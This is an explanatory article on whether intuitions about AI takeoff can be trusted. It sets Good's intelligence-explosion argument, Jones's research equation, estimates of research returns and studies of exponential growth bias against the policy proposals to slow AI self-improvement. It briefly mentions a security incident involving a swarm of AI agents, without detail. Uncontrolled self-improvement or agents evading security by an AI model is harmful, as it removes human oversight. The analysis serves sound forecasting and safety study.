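# Can intuitions about AI takeoff and the economics of self-improvement be trusted without detailed modelling?

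## What do intuitions about AI takeoff claim, and what does a model add?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or more. The main reason to expect a fast one is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps do the research that produces better AI. AI companies already use their models this way, though people still direct much of the work. Nobody has settled whether the process will keep speeding up, slow down as the easy discoveries run out, or stall because it needs something AI cannot supply, such as chips.

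Most people with a firm view on AI takeoff reached it by intuition, meaning informal judgement from analogy, experience or verbal argument. Economists and AI researchers have also built explicit models by defining quantities, linking them with equations and assigning numbers to the unknowns, so that anyone can recompute the conclusion.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He had already written in *Speculations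 on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion "will clearly occur". According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing made a similar prediction in 1951, saying that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

Good's argument is hard to fault up to the point where a machine designs a better machine. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, so an intelligence explosion also requires designers to get better faster than their problems get harder, which Good took for granted.

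Suppose a machine takes a year to double its skill at design, and that twice the skill means twice the speed of work. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second lasts a year and a half and the third two and a quarter years. Every machine still designs a better machine, as Good said it would, but progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second lasts nine months and the third less than seven, and any number of doublings takes less than four years in total.

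In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show how small a difference can decide whether growth continues or levels off. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below one, the output would have levelled off. No one can tell 0.999 from 1.001 by verbal argument. Yudkowsky also noted that Good's starting condition was stronger than necessary, because a machine that is very good at building AI might set off the process while it is still poor at other things.

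### Four common intuitions

Four informal views recur in discussions of takeoff. They all sound like common sense and can be stated as claims that evidence could contradict.

The intuition is that smarter systems build smarter systems, so progress keeps accelerating. In testable form, it claims that each doubling of AI's ability would take less time than the last, even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Yudkowsky's case for it starts from human evolution, which did not need ten times as long for the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as for the step before. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself directly. He called his summary of the evolutionary record incredibly oversimplified, and evolution is a blind search through genes, so it may tell us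 little about engineering. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reduces the matter to whether doubling research effort on AI algorithms, while the number of chips stays constant, at least doubles the algorithms' quality.

The opposite intuition is that ideas get harder to find, so progress fades. In January 2018, a computer scientist argued for this on the Princeton CITP blog, using computer chess as evidence. Over more than thirty years, hardware and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings rose only linearly. If designing AI resembles playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

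How progress looks depends heavily on the choice of scale, though. Each gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chess ratings also don't measure how quickly the next improvement arrives, which is what matters for takeoff. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also objects that such arguments ignore the extra resources an AI could use and the outsized returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. The fading view would be wrong if doubling times kept shrinking while outside inputs stayed fixed.

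Other people expect some scarce input always to limit progress. Besides thought, AI research needs data and chips, both for running experiments and for training the finished model. If a company had a million AI researchers but a fixed stock of chips, most of them might be waiting to run experiments. This argument fails if cleverer researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments, because thought would then substitute for chips. It also matters when the limit is reached, since one reached only after a thousandfold improvement would end a takeoff rather than prevent it.

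Finally, many people think that big changes have always been gradual and that this one will be too. The Princeton post cites Moore's Law, under which computing power grew roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades but changed society only slowly. That is evidence about how fast society absorbs a technology, and it leaves open how fast the technology can improve. Economic growth has also been less steady than the intuition suggests. By 80,000 Hours' figures, it was close to zero before agriculture, perhaps 0.1% a year after it, and more than 1% a year after the industrial revolution. Those shifts still took far longer than the months that a fast takeoff would allow.

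A person can hold several of these views without contradiction. AI progress could keep accelerating for a year, use up the easy ideas, then stall until new chip factories were built, while most of the economy adjusted slowly.

### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

People who argue about takeoff often use "recursive self-improvement" for quite different claims. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids the phrase and defines four narrower terms.

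| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today becomes an input to it tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training |
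| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

The weakest of these claims is that feedback exists, and it holds for almost any technology. For example, engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. News that AI writes much of an AI company's code therefore shows that a feedback loop exists, but not how strong it is.

Automatability concerns what AI could do at a given price, and companies might still keep human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues find that some writers treat it as sufficient. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes how progress could jump when AI takes over the work, then slow again because the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it. Acceleration can also come before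 full automation, with people still doing some of the work, so long as the speed-up does not depend on hiring more of them.

Most of the real disagreement is about self-sustaining acceleration, which need not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code is 50% efficient, AI can double its efficiency, but no more than that. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

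The claim that progress becomes infinite in finite time is stronger than the claim that it keeps accelerating. Suppose successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on, with each time equal to 12 months divided by the doubling's place in the sequence. Progress accelerates forever, but the total time also grows without bound, so progress is never infinite at any finite time. In practice no physical quantity becomes infinite, and an equation that gives this result has left out some limit. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any AI-driven progress that becomes very fast. A sceptic who rejects an explosion in the mathematical sense may therefore agree with an enthusiast who expects one in Forethought's sense.

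### From hunch to simulation

In his lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds computer models of epidemics and societies, argues that people cannot choose to do without models. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running one. But the assumptions behind a hunch are hidden, and nobody knows whether they are consistent or fit the data. Other people can only wait and see whether the hunch comes true.

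A verbal argument makes its premises visible, so others can challenge them, which is how critics found the gap in the argument behind "unquestionably". It rarely includes estimates of how large the effects would be. Some authors attach probabilities. Forethought, for example, puts the chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration at roughly 50%. Such a figure makes a view clearer, but other people cannot recompute it unless they also know how the authors weighed the evidence.

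Readers can dispute the numbers in a back-of-envelope sum. 80,000 Hours starts from 10 million digital workers and notes that, each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run. At a tripling per year, three years of progress in one year would multiply the workforce by 27, to 270 million. A reader who thinks doubling is more realistic can redo the sum and get 80 million. But redoing the sum doesn't test its premise that three years of progress will fit into one.

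A calibrated model links such premises with equations and fits them to data. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, adds about 4.5 points. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, since both had been roughly tripling every year. The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points more than double research effort, which works out at about 15% more effort per point.

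They compared that threshold with Anthropic's experience. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop fell short of the threshold.

Because the calculation is explicit, readers can see how easily a different input would change this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop back under the threshold. They also expect each further point to be worth more than the last. The calculation is too uncertain to settle whether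 AI progress is now self-sustaining, but it shows which measurements would settle it.

Simulations run the equations forward in time, often many times with different numbers. Tom Davidson of Forethought built a model that covers both the strength of the loop and the constraints that would eventually slow it. In March 2025, he estimated that one year would most likely bring three years of progress, and possibly as many as ten. 80,000 Hours took its premise from this result. Simulations let researchers vary one assumption at a time to find out which ones change the answer and where the thresholds are. Epstein doubts that anyone can do this in their head.

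Adding equations also means choosing more numbers, and Epstein grants that models of policy questions do not remove the need for judgement. Yudkowsky wanted every camp in the takeoff debate to write down its growth curves, but he conceded that economists have plenty of formal models of whole economies and still argue over which ones the evidence supports. He expected most of the benefit to come from making explicit how people's informal arguments worked.

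### Takeoff speed and the proposals to slow AI

By late 2026 these questions had entered policy. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed their request to intense competition combined with the faster progress that automation brings. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. One was a security incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and the other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

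In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a proposal for legal speed limits on self-improvement. Under Amodei's plan, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait.

How much such a pause slows self-improvement depends on how long each cycle would otherwise take. Forethought estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months. A 14-day pause would lengthen a three-month cycle by at most about 15%, while a 90-day pause could double it. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, a 14-day pause could double it.

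On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith doubts that slowing down would help against a true explosion. He argues that if some level of ability sets one off, halving the pace of progress only delays it, say from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037, and AI safety research would be left behind as soon as it began. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are already good enough to learn from.

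## How well do people judge compounding and feedback without calculation?

Anyone who holds one of the informal views about takeoff has to picture how several quantities will grow together. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this skill since the 1970s, using simple puzzles with known answers. Most of their experiments isolate one difficulty, such as compounding growth, accumulation or delayed feedback, whereas a takeoff would combine them all.

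### Compounding

Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the classic experiment on compounding in 1975. They showed people a yearly index that began 3, 7, 20 and kept multiplying by about 2.7, then asked what it would be in 1979, the tenth year. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half of that.

A 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes a pattern in these errors. If the true series is e^(bx), where b sets the growth rate and x counts the steps, people typically continued it as though b were less than a fifth of its real size. Someone who made this error about a quantity that was going to double five times would predict at most a twofold rise instead of a 32-fold one. Seeing more of the series did not make people's predictions more accurate.

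*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people made considerably smaller errors in extrapolating an exponential series when the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of those who worked with numbers extrapolated the falling series correctly. Writers on AI can use either form, since they can describe better algorithms as a rise in efficiency or as a fall in the computing needed.

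Logarithmic charts can also help people judge exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. Participants were precise and nearly unbiased with straight lines but underestimated exponential curves. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Such a chart is therefore useful for following AI progress so far, but the dispute about takeoff is over whether the line will bend.

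Mathematical training alone does not seem to prevent the error. In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, people from the humanities and the formal sciences did equally badly before a short lesson, but those with more mathematical training learned more from it.

People make the same mistake with their own money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as the tendency to intuitively judge exponential functions as if they were straight lines. They used household surveys that asked people how much they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because each instalment reduces the debt, so the borrower doesn't owe the full $1,000 all year. More biased households borrowed more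 and saved less than others with similar characteristics. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that having something at stake does not remove the bias.

### Accumulation

Research effort is a flow, like water from a tap, and the discoveries it produces are a stock, like the water in a bath. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested whether people can work out how a stock will change from its flows. They gave 173 graduate students at MIT's business school a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

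Almost everyone could read the graph. When asked in which minute the most people entered the store, 96% were right, and 95% were right about when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest. Finding when it was fullest needs no arithmetic. The store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13, where the two lines cross. But 29% of the students chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest.

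Cronin and colleagues tried several ways to eliminate the error. Shortening the series made no significant difference, whether people saw it as a graph, a table or a written description, and neither did replacing the store with a bathtub. In another version, undergraduates were told which of their answers were wrong and could leave early once they had answered everything correctly. Only 16% identified the fullest minute on the first attempt, and 15% of the others did so on the second. After an hour, about a fifth still had not found it.

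Another 282 students from the same business-school course drew the number of people in the store over time. Nearly half drew the wrong shape, and 71% of those drawings copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues call this shortcut the correlation heuristic. In one version, the number of people entering rose steadily while the number leaving stayed constant. The store should then fill faster and faster, but about half the students drew a straight line.

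The shortcut of assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its inflow works when the inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. AI research has been close to that case. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have grown at similar rates, so people could forecast one from the other without understanding how they are connected. The pattern would break if growth in research effort sped up or stalled. If a company stopped adding researchers, for example, its algorithms would keep improving, just as a bath keeps filling under a steady tap.

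Some researchers think these puzzles make people look worse than they are. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that graphs and coordinate systems may have hidden what participants understood. People did no better with the table and text versions, which counts against that explanation. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reports the same failure among 400 participants, though some variables influenced their answers.

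Education probably helps somewhat. The MIT students did better than 47 Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates who saw the same data, sometimes with a different cover story. Of the Carnegie Mellon students, 28% identified the fullest point and 26% the emptiest. Most of the MIT students still got at least one of the two questions wrong.

### Delayed feedback

People find it even harder to control a system that responds late to their own decisions. Sterman studied this in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published as a journal article in 1989) using the beer distribution game, a board game from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and place their own, which take several weeks to arrive. A case of beer in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but cannot deliver costs a dollar. Customers buy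 four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 on.

That single step up in demand drove the factory's orders from 4 cases a week to an average peak of 32. Players along the chain ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much of it. Sterman found that the 11 teams with reliable records had costs averaging ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information. He had tuned the rule to this game, so part of the gap reflects hindsight.

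The players' main mistake was to forget about beer they had ordered but not yet received. When Sterman fitted an equation to each player's decisions, he found that the average player took only about a third of this beer into account. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. Asked to sketch customer demand, they drew it rising and falling, although it had been constant since week 5.

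The players ranged from undergraduates to senior executives, but Sterman did not report their results separately, so his results do not show whether management experience helped. He doubted that experience would teach people much, because those who blame outside events do not look for faults in their own decisions. Better information does not fully solve the problem either. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes of these swings and told all the players the distribution of demand, but the swings persisted.

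AI development also has orders in the pipeline, such as chips that companies have bought but not yet installed. Someone who judges the pace of AI only from the models already on sale will miss these orders. But players in the beer game ordered both too much and too little, so misjudging delays could lead people to expect a takeoff that is either too fast or too slow.

### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

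Most of these participants were new to the task, but experienced people in some professions have excellent intuitions. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) tries to establish when to trust them. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement, and Klein the skill of people such as fire commanders, but they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

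Such skill can develop only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what an expert observes now reliably indicates what happens next, and the expert must have been able to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions well enough, but in Kahneman and Klein's view long-term political forecasting does not, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts were no better at such forecasting than untrained newspaper readers.

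Takeoff mostly fails the test of regularity. Nobody has seen one, and the nearest precedents, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, are few and very different from one another. Some parts of the process are more regular. Algorithmic efficiency, for instance, has a track record that can inform an informal guess about next year's improvement. But that record comes from a period when people did most of the research, while forecasts of takeoff are about what happens after AI takes over that work.

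People have had no feedback on their predictions about AI takeoff. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in 1959, and the prediction was still untested when he died fifty years later. AI researchers do get quick feedback on narrower matters, such as whether a change to an algorithm improves a model. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others. A financial analyst may be good at judging how well a company will do but unable to tell whether its shares are cheap. Similarly, an AI researcher may be good at choosing the next experiment but bad at estimating how long a takeoff would last. Developers can even misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

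Feeling confident doesn't help people tell these cases apart. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often depends on whether a person's information fits together, even when that information is flimsy.

Their conditions apply to judgements that draw on experience. Many people in the takeoff debate instead rely on a chain of reasoning, which others can examine step by step, whoever proposed it. The conditions do rule out deferring to someone's feel for the subject just because they have worked in AI for a long time.

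### Judgement against statistical rules

When experts' intuitions are unreliable, a formula often does better. Kahneman and Klein report a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical or other mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

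Much of the rules' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Goldberg fitted an equation to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, each clinician's equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician, whose judgement varied from one occasion to the next. Sterman found a smaller effect of the same kind in the beer game, where replacing players with equations that described their own behaviour reduced costs by about 5%.

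This record does not apply directly to models of takeoff. Building such a rule requires many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions stable enough that the rule does not become obsolete. Hospitals have records of many past patients, but there are no past takeoffs to study. A takeoff model is still useful because the same assumptions always lead to the same conclusion, but that consistency does not make the assumptions right.

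### Forecasting COVID-19

An epidemic resembles a takeoff more than a diagnosis does, because infections produce more infections, people change their behaviour in response, and deaths follow after a delay. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues collected weekly forecasts from researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. They compared the crowd's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead with those from two of their own epidemiological models and from a combination of other teams' models.

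For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than that of the combined models for cases, but 26% higher for deaths. The score penalises both misses and needlessly wide ranges. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may be good at foreseeing changes that are hard to model, but may struggle to judge exactly how deaths follow from cases. Such a difficulty would fit the laboratory evidence on accumulation and delay.

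Neither the crowd of human forecasters nor the models predicted that Covid-19 cases in Germany would stop rising in November 2020. One model, which assumed that the latest growth rate would continue, overshot the most. The human forecasters adapted fastest, possibly because they knew about new restrictions and a change in testing rules, but they were far too confident. The ranges that should have contained the number of cases 90% of the time did so only 55% of the time two weeks ahead, and 38% four weeks ahead.

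This result doesn't clearly show that intuition beats calculation. The typical forecast combined the views of only six people, more than half of the participants described themselves as experts, and they were free to consult models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the comparison in the summer of 2021. People and models performed about equally well overall, and the result depended on the scoring method. They also cite earlier work by Farrow and colleagues, in which people beat computer models at forecasting seasonal flu in the United States but did worse than the models on an outbreak of chikungunya. That disease was largely new to the Americas, as AI takeoff would be to everyone.

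People did much worse when they had to look further ahead. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four numerical predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts, who included epidemiologists and statisticians, were more accurate and had a better sense of their own uncertainty than even the most numerate quarter of the public. But they still substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would become. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a similar pattern from a British survey in March 2020, in which healthcare workers predicted better than other people but still guessed too low.

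These surveys are a better guide to the takeoff debate than the weekly forecasts, because a weekly forecaster can correct a mistake when new figures come out a few days later, while someone with a view about takeoff may have to wait years.

### From the laboratory to the takeoff debate

None of these experiments tested people who specialise in AI takeoff. Participants in the department-store study usually spent less than ten minutes on it, and probably few of them cared about the answer. People who argue about takeoff in public have years to think, can use spreadsheets and logarithmic charts, and have opponents who look for their mistakes. Someone who, like Yudkowsky, argues from the growth factor of a nuclear reactor is unlikely to mistake exponential growth for linear growth.

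Still, experts do not always apply what they know. Kahneman and Klein describe an early experiment in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. The participants relied on intuition and chose poorly, even though they knew the relevant rules.

Public debate can correct such errors only if people show their working. Otherwise, years of arguing may make them better at defending their view without making it more accurate.

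The best-documented of these errors is underestimating growth, but this does not show that takeoff will be faster than most people expect. The experimenters chose series that they knew to be exponential, and nobody knows whether future AI progress will be. A forecaster who has learned to distrust straight lines can also overshoot, as the epidemic model did in Germany.

The machine described earlier doubles its skill at design in its first year. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it reaches eight times its original skill after 4.75 years. Extending the first year's growth in a straight line would give a little under six times by then, while assuming steady doubling would give 27 times, so the person with the bias makes the more accurate forecast.

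If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the one before, the machine reaches eight times its original skill in about 2.3 years. For that date, a straight-line forecast gives 3.3 times and a steady-doubling forecast gives 5 times, so even a forecaster with no exponential growth bias would guess too low. A forecaster who saw only the first year could not tell the two cases apart without knowing how much harder each doubling gets.

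## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or fades?

The machine in the earlier example sped up or slowed down depending on how much harder each doubling was than the one before. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that describes this, to explain how research drives economic growth. Several recent models of AI takeoff start from this equation.

### Jones's equation

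In the notation that writers on AI now use, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For Jones it meant the productivity of an economy, but in models of AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. In practice, λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52).

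β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and they can make each one only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from the data that AI models learn from. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes that team about 1.41 times as long as the last, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

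If β is at all above zero, a team of constant size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains. Economies have kept growing anyway, which Jones explained by the growing number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

The two exponents determine how much more effort steady progress needs. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). This stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as L. That ratio is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times that algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (When effort grows at a steady percentage, its running total ends up growing at the same percentage.)

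### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research. The amount of AI labour then depends on how many chips there are and how efficiently AI runs on them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = C · A, where C is the stock of chips. Putting C · A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If the stock of chips is fixed, only A changes in this expression. When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. When λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises, and when the two are equal, A grows exponentially at a steady rate. λ is larger than β exactly when r is above one.

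Neither δ nor C affects this condition. Doubling a company's stock of chips once would speed up every later step but would not turn a fading loop into an accelerating one. A stock that kept growing would be different, because it would add research labour every year.

A high r can lead to runaway progress only if the technology does its own research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 for computing hardware, though this may be somewhat too high. On that estimate, the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Hardware progress has not run away, because people still had to design the chips.

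Replacing L with C · A also assumes that better algorithms provide more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Tadepalli worries instead that numbers can't always make up for skill. If they could, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Counting copies probably overestimates what a mediocre AI could achieve and underestimates what a brilliant one could.

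### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 0.5, so each doubling of A takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers. If λ is 0.6, together they work 1.52 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 0.93 times as long (1.41/1.52). If λ is 0.4, they work only 1.32 times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 1.07 times as long.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
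|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% shorter | About 7% longer |
| Eleventh doubling, compared with the first | Half as long | Twice as long |
| Total time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

A modest change in λ determines whether progress keeps slowing down or accelerates for as long as the equation holds.

Yet over the first ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times more efficient, the fading path takes less than twice as long as the accelerating one. After twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, the accelerating path has taken about 11 times as long as its first doubling and the fading path about 42 times.

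The initial speed of self-improvement can matter more than whether it later speeds up or fades. Forethought estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every six months, and that fully automating the research might cut this to a month or two. The accelerating path takes almost four years to reach a thousandfold gain if its first doubling takes six months, while the fading path takes 14 months if its first doubling takes one month.

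How sharply progress speeds up or slows down depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, r, does not determine it alone. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take about 11% less time than the last, instead of 7% less.

### Published estimates of r

AI does not yet do all of its own research, so economists estimate r from the period when people did it. The easiest method is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. For example, Forethought cites an analysis of many kinds of algorithm, in which the median one became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

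*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends this division only for rough estimates, because it can mislead when λ is small. With more data, researchers can add random variation to Jones's equation and find the values of λ and β that fit best. They need to know the level of efficiency on at least four dates, and in practice many more.

Computer chess offers an unusually detailed record. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024, and measured how much less computing each new version needed to play as well as an older one. Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish began to use neural networks, so they chose equations that allow for sudden jumps as well as gradual drift. They estimated r at 0.83. The Princeton critic who expected self-improvement to fade also relied on chess, but used Elo ratings,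 which have the problem of scale. The 0.83 estimate avoids that problem and still slightly favors fading.

Other researchers looked at areas closer to modern AI. Forethought's main evidence was an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which used the number of researchers in the field as the input and found a median r of 1.4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), also writing for Forethought, put r for image recognition at 1.2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as the input. Tadepalli measured efficiency growth against staff growth at leading AI companies, and collected most of the other estimates for comparison.

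| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

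Most of the central estimates are above one, but nearly all the ranges extend both above and below it. Only the range for language models lies entirely above one, and its lower end is barely above it. The estimates also provide less independent support than their number suggests, because half of them concern image recognition.

Forethought also cites Epoch AI's estimates of r, which are 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, though it considers these less relevant to leading AI systems. Its own best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4, which allows for two kinds of progress that the measurements miss. Developers improve models after their main training, for instance by giving them tools, and new models can do things that older ones could not do at all. Forethought thought each of these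 might double r.

It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the measured progress while their supply of chips was growing, and a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth. More chips let researchers run more experiments and work at scales nobody has tried before, where easy discoveries may remain.

These corrections are educated guesses, and each is large enough to change whether self-improvement is predicted to speed up or fade. If new abilities count for as much as Forethought thinks possible, a measured value of 0.8 would double to 1.6, while a fixed supply of chips could halve a value of 1.4 to 0.7.

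### Why research effort is hard to measure

Anyone estimating r must decide whose work to count as input. For chess, Erdil and colleagues say one could defend counting only the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input gives a lower estimate of r.

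The choice makes a large difference for AI. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have more than doubled every year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and Tadepalli uses a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. But across the whole sector, research and engineering staff have grown by only about 23% a year. Using that figure would raise Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

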